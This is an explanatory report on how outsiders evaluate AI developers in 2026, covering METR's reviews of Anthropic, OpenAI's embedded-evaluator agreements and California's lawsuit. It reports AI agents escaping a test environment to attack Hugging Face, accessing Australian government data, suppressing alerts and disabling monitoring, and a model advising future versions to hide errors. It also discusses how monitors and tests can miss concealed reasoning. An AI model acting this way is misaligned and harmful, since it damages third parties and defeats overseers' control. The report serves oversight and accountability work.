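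Anthropic had to correct one of its checklist answers, though there is no reason to think that anyone lied. It had first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. Reviewers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model that has learned to make its reasoning look innocent will leave fewer signs. METR's request for details led Anthropic to investigate, and it found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

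METR disclosed the limits of what it could check. It had wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, to find out whether their accounts matched, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computation behind its models had grown. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement, but made no changes. METR also thought that Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out the possibility that a model recognises when it is being tested and behaves well for that reason. The objection did not change METR's conclusion, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable, a reason that will weaken as models become more capable.

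METR was more critical in a May 2026 review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. The evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report alone.

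It agreed anyway, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR had run its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. The tests are stronger evidence than the lack of reports, since a developer that had automated part of its research might prefer not to announce it.

METR agreed with Anthropic in both reviews, but the quality of the evidence differed. In 2025 Anthropic's evidence was good enough to support its main claim. In 2026 the claim was probably true, but the survey provided almost no evidence for it, because the answers might have been much the same if the claim had been false. A company that relies on such a survey will be right while its models are incapable of the work, but may not find out when they become capable of it. Anthropic responded to the criticism, and METR expected it to publish a corrected version.

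### Who knew about the incidents, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but it took OpenAI until 20 July to establish that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI announced this the next day, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

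This matters whenever a developer claims to watch its tests closely. If OpenAI had announced on 15 July that it knew of no serious incident in its testing, the statement would have been sincere but wrong, and an outsider who had questioned every employee would have learned nothing more.

OpenAI later let outsiders see some of its records of what the agents had done. Mother Jones reported that the outsiders were two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit. They had two days on site at first, and further invitations brought the total to six. According to METR's August report, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to read nearly 4,000 a day. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgement and reliability than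 human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Mother Jones concluded that the investigation was "not exactly a complete study". The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but most of its criticism rests on limits the investigators had admitted. Their findings are still much more useful than OpenAI's account alone would have been. They are less reliable about what was absent than about what the team found, because an AI agent that misses a message leaves no trace of having missed it.

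Another case took longer to come to light. In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites, according to a court complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The access involved a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Anyone judging OpenAI by its known incidents in July and August would therefore have missed this one.

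How badly this reflects on OpenAI depends on when it learned of the access. If it knew in June, it waited about three months to tell the Australian government. If it found the access only while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack, it failed to monitor its models adequately but may have told Australia fairly soon after finding out. OpenAI has said that it reviewed its models' activity more broadly and notified the affected organisations, which is consistent with the second possibility but does not prove it.

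### California's allegations and OpenAI's answer

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that the company broke the state's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and created a public nuisance. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping from the test environment. He calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

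OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. No court has ruled on the allegations.

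The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK. These are the company's own reports, and most may not have involved an attack on anyone. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a paper in which OpenAI researchers found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

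Much of the case against OpenAI rests on OpenAI's own disclosures. That is no defence if the allegations are true, because a company can be frank in its technical reports and still mislead the public in its general statements. But other developers will notice that the company that made these disclosures was sued, which gives them one more reason not to look hard for incidents. The suit could still help if the court punishes misleading statements and counts the disclosures in OpenAI's favour. The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation, which would be trivial for OpenAI unless there were many thousands of violations. It also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, and that amount might not be trivial.

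### Disclosures against interest

Companies have little reason to invent failures, so their admissions are usually more believable than their favourable claims about themselves. OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers of Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, though both companies could have disclosed less.

An admission is better evidence of a company's honesty when the problem would probably have stayed hidden without it. When OpenAI came forward in July, Hugging Face had already made the breach public and someone else might have traced the attack to OpenAI, so even a secretive company might have confessed. The October disclosure about disabled monitoring is better evidence of candour, since the agents were inside OpenAI and no outside victim was likely to reveal the problem. Even then, OpenAI was under pressure, because California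 served it with an investigative subpoena the same month.

METR's reviews also count in the developers' favour. Anthropic let critics see confidential material, accepted corrections, and allowed METR to publish its finding that one of Anthropic's arguments was inadequate. But METR reviewed arguments that Anthropic had chosen to submit. A company that expected a damaging review could decline to take part. Most of the industry's claims have had no comparable check.

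### The failures nobody has reported

An incident becomes public only if someone notices it and someone reports it. In an invented example, a careful company has 100 incidents in a year, notices 90% of them and reports 90% of those, so the public hears of 81. A careless company has 400, notices 20% and reports 10% of those, so the public hears of eight. The careless company would look about ten times safer to anyone who compared only the known incidents.

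The list of 80 incidents at OpenAI therefore can't show that OpenAI is worse than a competitor that has reported three, or better than one that has reported none. The record also can't show what share of safety statements are false. Unreported failures would make developers look more truthful than they are, but journalists seldom write about promises a company kept, which makes developers look less truthful. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

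The record is much more useful for refuting general claims, because a single counterexample is enough, however many other cases remain hidden. One corrected checklist answer shows that a careful developer can be wrong about its own model, and the Hugging Face attack shows that a developer can fail to notice a serious incident for a week. Anthropic's revised policy shows that a company can withdraw a prominent safety pledge if it comes to believe the drawbacks are too great.

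Outsiders could estimate the number of hidden incidents if they could search a company's records themselves. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by comparing two independent catches. Suppose a company found 80 incidents in its records, and an outside team searching the same records found 40, of which 20 were already on the company's list. The company had found half of the outside team's incidents, which suggests that it found about half of all incidents and that the total is near 160. The true figure would probably be higher, because an incident that is hard for one team to spot is usually hard for the other. The method also fails if the company decides which records the outside team may search.

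## What an outside evaluator must be able to see

A developer owns its records, so it decides which ones an outside team may search. For years, most outsiders saw very few. They queried a model, usually a nearly finished one, and recorded what it did. OpenAI has supported this kind of testing on early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests in areas including hacking, deception and laboratory planning. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to show evaluators much more, though on different terms. The value of those terms depends on which claims each kind of access can test.

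### What each kind of access can test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was the first full statement of the argument. An evaluator with "black-box" access can only send prompts to a model and read the replies. "White-box" access also lets the evaluator examine the model's internals. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and used the model, such as code, training data and internal test results.

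Black-box access is enough to refute a claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability. A tester can also measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, but she cannot see whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. The difference matters because someone who stole the model's weights would not be constrained by the filter. It is also very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the specific settings of the test, Alex Mallen says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Mallen works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents, because more things can vary.

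With white-box access, an evaluator can read the model's weights and the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. She can use these to calculate which changes to a prompt push the model most strongly towards answering, instead of guessing which wording might get past its refusals. She can also retrain a copy to remove the refusals and then test what it can do, as someone who stole the weights could. An unsafe model is less likely to pass these tests than ordinary questioning, so a pass is stronger evidence that the model is safe. The developer need not hand over the weights, because the evaluator can run her own analyses on the developer's machines, as Casper and colleagues pointed out.

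But examining a model's internals does not show an evaluator how the company behaved. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for instance on whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. According to Apollo, tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do this deeper kind of evaluation itself, but its point about Hugging Face is hard to dispute, since the agents attacked during a private OpenAI test.

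Apollo Research would rather examine the training run. Its list of what such an examination could cover includes checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), the tasks the model practised on, transcripts of its attempts, the scores it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

An outside evaluator may need to talk to employees as well as read records, because an important record may be missing. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found flaws in the written argument, including that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. A careful reader can find that kind of omission from the text alone. She is unlikely to guess that one team recorded an incident and never passed it on, but an employee might tell her.

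Interviews also helped METR with a study, published in November, of how fast Anthropic was developing its models. METR had test scores for unreleased models and other internal data as well, and it concluded that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Nobody could have worked that out by querying Claude. (Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the study was separate from the company's embedded evaluators.)

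### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, grades audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The scale broadly measures how far an auditor's conclusion depends on the company's honesty. Brundage now leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes the scale.

At AAL-1, an auditor spends a limited time on particular systems and relies heavily on information the company supplies. She can conclude that the company's claims fit what she saw, but not that it showed her everything important. At AAL-2, she sees more non-public information and can compare the company's statements with its internal records, so she can draw conclusions with moderate confidence. At AAL-3, she depends on the company still less. At AAL-4, the checking is continuous, and her conclusion should hold even if the company is trying to deceive her.

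An auditor at AAL-4 could establish beyond much doubt that a model is dangerous, so a high level does not mean that the model is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them, and it calls for work to make the higher levels technically feasible. These levels would matter most to a party that relies on the audit and has good reason to expect deception, such as a rival state, because it would gain little from a finding that assumes the company told the truth.

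### The September pledges and Anthropic's three tiers

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow the rate at which its models improve. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so that they could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that OpenAI would match this, calling it "employee-like access".

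The pledges left the terms to negotiation. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 15 October Anthropic announced a system with three tiers:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
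- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may dispute in public.
- In the top tier, they have similar publication rights and roughly the access of an employee.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic had previously named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with the work led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. That arrangement is at an earlier stage and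 gives more limited access.

Anthropic also set out four conditions for evaluators of frontier models. Evaluators need enough expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, for example because the model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. They must be financially and operationally independent of the company, have access that extends to training and safeguards, and be free to publish. An evaluator in the lowest tier does not meet the last condition, because Anthropic can stop it from publishing. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

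### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs (quoted in Mowshowitz's 2026 blog post, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

Apollo has the most detailed terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has limited Apollo's access to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that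 this is less than METR had proposed. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main phase of training.

Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse what happens inside models during training. ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. Under the accountants' rule that a report needs a user other than the responsible party, much of this work would be consultancy. It may well make the models safer, but outsiders can rely only on what Goodfire publishes.

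| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models subvert their developer | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further study of monitoring, agreed in outline | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
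| Duration | Unclear | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Systems seen | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data, rewards and monitoring systems | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Models and safety documents that OpenAI approves | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Choice of interviewees | Staff may speak as they would to a colleague | OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Unclear | OpenAI approves | Unclear |
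| Right to publish | Yes, with redactions in narrow categories | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material | Yes, after redactions | Yes, after redactions | Yes, as the work progresses |
| Reported by | Reuters, Infobae | Mowshowitz, UA.News | Mowshowitz | ITPro, Mother Jones | Mowshowitz, Mother Jones |

### Apollo's four claims

Nobody can check "the model is safe" as it stands, so Apollo started from a narrower worry. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo then asks whether a model ever tries to subvert the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. It argues that a developer can safely continue only if it can make four claims with confidence:

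1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke the model, suggest that it has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, the company would detect it.

The claim about training concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score called a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Suppose a model learning to write software sometimes switches off a monitor that slows it down. If those attempts earned an average reward of 0.8 and otherwise similar attempts earned 0.5, training was making the model more likely to switch off monitors, whatever the developer intended. An evaluator can discover this only from the transcripts and rewards, which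 OpenAI has agreed to provide. She has reason to look because, according to UA.News, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users.

Testing for a tendency towards subversion requires access to the model and a way to check that the tests work. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested, so a clean result could mean that the model recognised the test. One way to check the tests is to run them on a model that researchers have deliberately trained to subvert its developer. A pass by the model being evaluated means little unless the tests catch the deliberately trained one. Even then, the tests could miss a model that developed the tendency by accident, which may be harder to catch.

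The claim that a model never attempted subversion is the hardest to establish, because a single exception refutes it. Suppose a company has 10 million transcripts of internal use and one contains an attempt. Six evaluators who each read 200 randomly chosen transcripts a day for 80 working days would read 96,000, giving them about a 1% chance of finding the attempt. If there were 100 attempts, they would have a 62% chance of finding at least one.

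Evaluators would do better to use automatic monitors to choose which transcripts to read, but their conclusion then depends on whether the monitors work. An evaluator can measure this by planting transcripts that contain subversive reasoning and counting how many the monitors flag. If they flag 90 out of 100, and real attempts are no harder to spot than planted ones, a real attempt has a one in ten chance of going unflagged. The test is less informative about a model that has learned to keep such reasoning out of what it writes, which is why METR pressed Anthropic in 2025 about how it had trained its models' chains of thought.

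Apollo's original claim in October was that subversive reasoning "would be detected", but OpenAI's announcement uses the word "detectable". A company could meet this weaker standard with transcripts that nobody reads. The change may not matter in practice, because the announcement adds that Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such behaviour, but Apollo's reports should make clear which claim it tested.

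The four claims cover only one route to disaster, and a developer would need further sets of claims for the others. All four could be true of a model that readily helps a customer design a weapon, or that a thief could easily steal. Still, Apollo's method lets an outsider identify exactly which part of the case for safety failed and what evidence would repair it.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

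In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have a very narrow scope, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not approved by OpenAI contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

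OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learned informally.

Apollo needs those official statements because its terms also bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An attestation still relies on OpenAI's own word. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

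On the published terms, the critics are right that OpenAI has not provided employee-like access. Ordinary employees do not need approval for each colleague they talk to, although few of them can see everything either. Mowshowitz also concludes that the access is not employee-like, though he welcomes the agreements and praises the choice of assessors. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, a looser commitment than Altman's pledge, which it did not mention.

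The shortfall does less damage to Apollo's work on whether training rewarded subversion, which mainly requires transcripts, rewards and code. Apollo will get at least some of each. Open conversation with employees matters more for finding problems that nobody thought to write into the agreement. Von Arx says that employees "help you find your blind spots", and they are less likely to do so if the company chose them. In its October proposals, METR asked for private staff interviews and said that evaluators would ideally have codebase access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

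### Whether six people are enough

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement. He said large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of documents, and thinks Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable. He still prefers the arrangement to having none. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, hopes it will become standard across the industry.

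Anthropic concedes that the banking parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic. It is also in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

Krell's objection is strongest against claims that something never happened. More staff would not fully answer it, since even sixty readers in the example above would miss a single attempt nine times out of ten. A small team can do much more to refute a claim. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that in a pilot at OpenAI in summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the company's monitoring system but did not verify the fixes. Six people who check a few important claims thoroughly will probably learn more than six who try to read everything. They should then say which parts of the company they did not examine.

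### The fear of leaks to rivals

AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside one developer could take its secrets to another. The risk is practical because METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Employees also leave for rivals, but companies accept that risk because they need their employees' work, and they may feel they need an evaluator's work less.

Anthropic has bound the METR team with confidentiality agreements and separated it from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team sees. This should reduce leaks, but it also prevents most of METR's experts from checking their colleagues' reasoning against the full evidence.

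A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. One example is architecture, which Anthropic withholds by default. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in written words, reviewers who read the words would miss more of the reasoning and might not know it. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, but METR would first have to know enough about the design to ask for them.

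## Public conclusions drawn from secret evidence

An evaluator can see all the evidence she needs and still be unable to show it to her readers. Suppose she wants to show that a model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent. Publishing her questions and the model's answers would be the most convincing evidence for chemists, but it would also give everyone any answer that turned out to be useful. If she wants to show how fast a company's research is moving, some of her best evidence will be about what made training more efficient, which is what competitors most want to know.

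In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot tell the public everything relevant to its safety work, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. But Anthropic can also remove evidence from their reports, and a company with something embarrassing to hide would also say that it cannot tell the public everything.

### Verdict, method, evidence and redactions

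If an evaluator publishes only her verdict, such as "the risk is low", readers can only decide whether to trust her. If she also publishes her method, they can judge whether her investigation would have found a problem. If she publishes the evidence, they can draw their own conclusions. She can also disclose whether the developer removed anything from her report and whether her verdict depends on the removed material, so that readers know how much of her reasoning they are missing.

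In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argues for "evidence transparency", which means publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators are not lying, she writes, but would not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. She expects three benefits. Companies would learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to arrange privately between competitors. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from fast progress, could help set standards. And anyone could see which evaluators are competent, so a company would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly one.

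Publishing the evidence would help other companies, which is also why Anthropic keeps it secret. Competitors may use details of Anthropic's monitoring to make their models safer, but they may also use details of its training to develop models faster. A good redaction policy would separate these two kinds of information, but some facts, such as what a company rewards its models for during training, belong to both. Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot be fully transparent. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, METR described its methods but left out the prompts it gave its AI agents.

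METR set out its approach to working with AI companies on 14 October 2026. It proposed that developers allow timely publication and that evaluators be open about redactions and limits on their access, as Reuters reported. Under this approach, METR can always disclose whether a developer used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what the developer removed, so readers can learn that evidence is missing even if they can't see it.

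Such a disclosure can be reassuring. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions, which covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. None of them affected METR's conclusions. Without this disclosure, a reader would have no reason to treat those conclusions differently from equally confident ones that rested mainly on redacted evidence.

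A count of redactions can still mislead, because a company does not need to redact material it never put in the report. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions on which the company wanted METR's opinion. But the report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

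### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, and it published the results on 5 November. This matters because a company whose models help build better models could suddenly produce dangerous capabilities. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

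Anthropic gave METR test scores and training-efficiency measures for unreleased models, along with figures on computing power, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which by agreement excluded some particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considered the company's best-informed people on the question, collected data and commented on the analysis. Their help probably prevented many mistakes, but it also meant that METR relied on the company for some of the evidence it used to judge the company. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

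Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The public evidence comes from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

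That interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. It covers uncertainty about each model's score, but not about which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

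| Basis of the estimate | Current rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same index, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's published figure for its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

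METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the 1.9 figure overstates the change, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

METR's main figure is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. An outsider with access only to released models could not have tested these three.

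METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this estimate very uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because people had answered quickly and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

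### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this at the top and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

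The missing material on bottlenecks may matter most to a government, because it bears on whether progress will accelerate. METR reported no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It also said that its understanding had changed several times as it received more detail, and that it was not confident in its assessment. Readers get this tentative conclusion but cannot see the details that changed METR's understanding.

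Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR was implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, since METR put its overall estimate near 2 even though some of the public analyses gave much lower figures. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR conceded that the report did not achieve evidence transparency, and that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

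Halfway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding, but it could have looked up the answer itself. Outsiders cannot tell whether it dropped the check because it disliked the answer or because it thought the check was too much trouble.

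### Two versions of the August risk report

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had read both the public and private versions of the risk report, which dated from August. It agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

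In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one of the company's main measures. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

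Anthropic did not lie, since its best estimate was below two and it had some reason to think the true figure was lower still. But a company whose best estimate was 1.2 could have published the same sentence. Readers could not have told the two cases apart, and would not have guessed that Anthropic itself thought it might have passed two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

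Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference, which is a good argument for showing evaluators the private one. It also counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour that it let METR publish the criticism, since it had the right to redact non-public information from this review too. Anthropic also published higher estimates as the autumn went on. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated the speedup at 1.5 or more in the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and the figure for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7.

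### McCandlish's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied to METR the same day that many of its conclusions matched his own. "We redacted a lot", he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In the statement, which ETV Bharat printed, he said the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

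If METR is right that Anthropic has doubled its pace, describing how it did so could help several less careful companies do the same. This is a serious argument for secrecy, but a company that had found a way to go five times faster would have an even better reason to hide the evidence. The public would then see the least evidence about the developments that affect it most.

Anthropic's reason is also more convincing for some redactions than for others. Estimates of algorithmic progress might point a competitor towards the most promising research. A competitor has less obvious use for a forecast of a future model's scores, though it might learn which investments were about to produce results. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the material. METR could have helped by giving its own opinion, as it did when it judged that Anthropic's redactions to its sabotage report were justified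 on balance and accurately marked (METR, 2025). Brinsa observes that in November METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

Commercial secrecy was clearly valuable at the time because Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month. McCandlish also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and of where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report could include some of what METR had to leave out, but Anthropic would choose which parts.

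### What secrecy costs the reader

Readers learn less from a verdict alone than from the evidence behind it. Suppose an evaluator examines a developer's claim and finds evidence that she would see 95% of the time if the claim were true and 9.5% of the time if it were false. Readers who could examine that evidence would multiply their odds that the claim is true by its likelihood ratio, which is 10.

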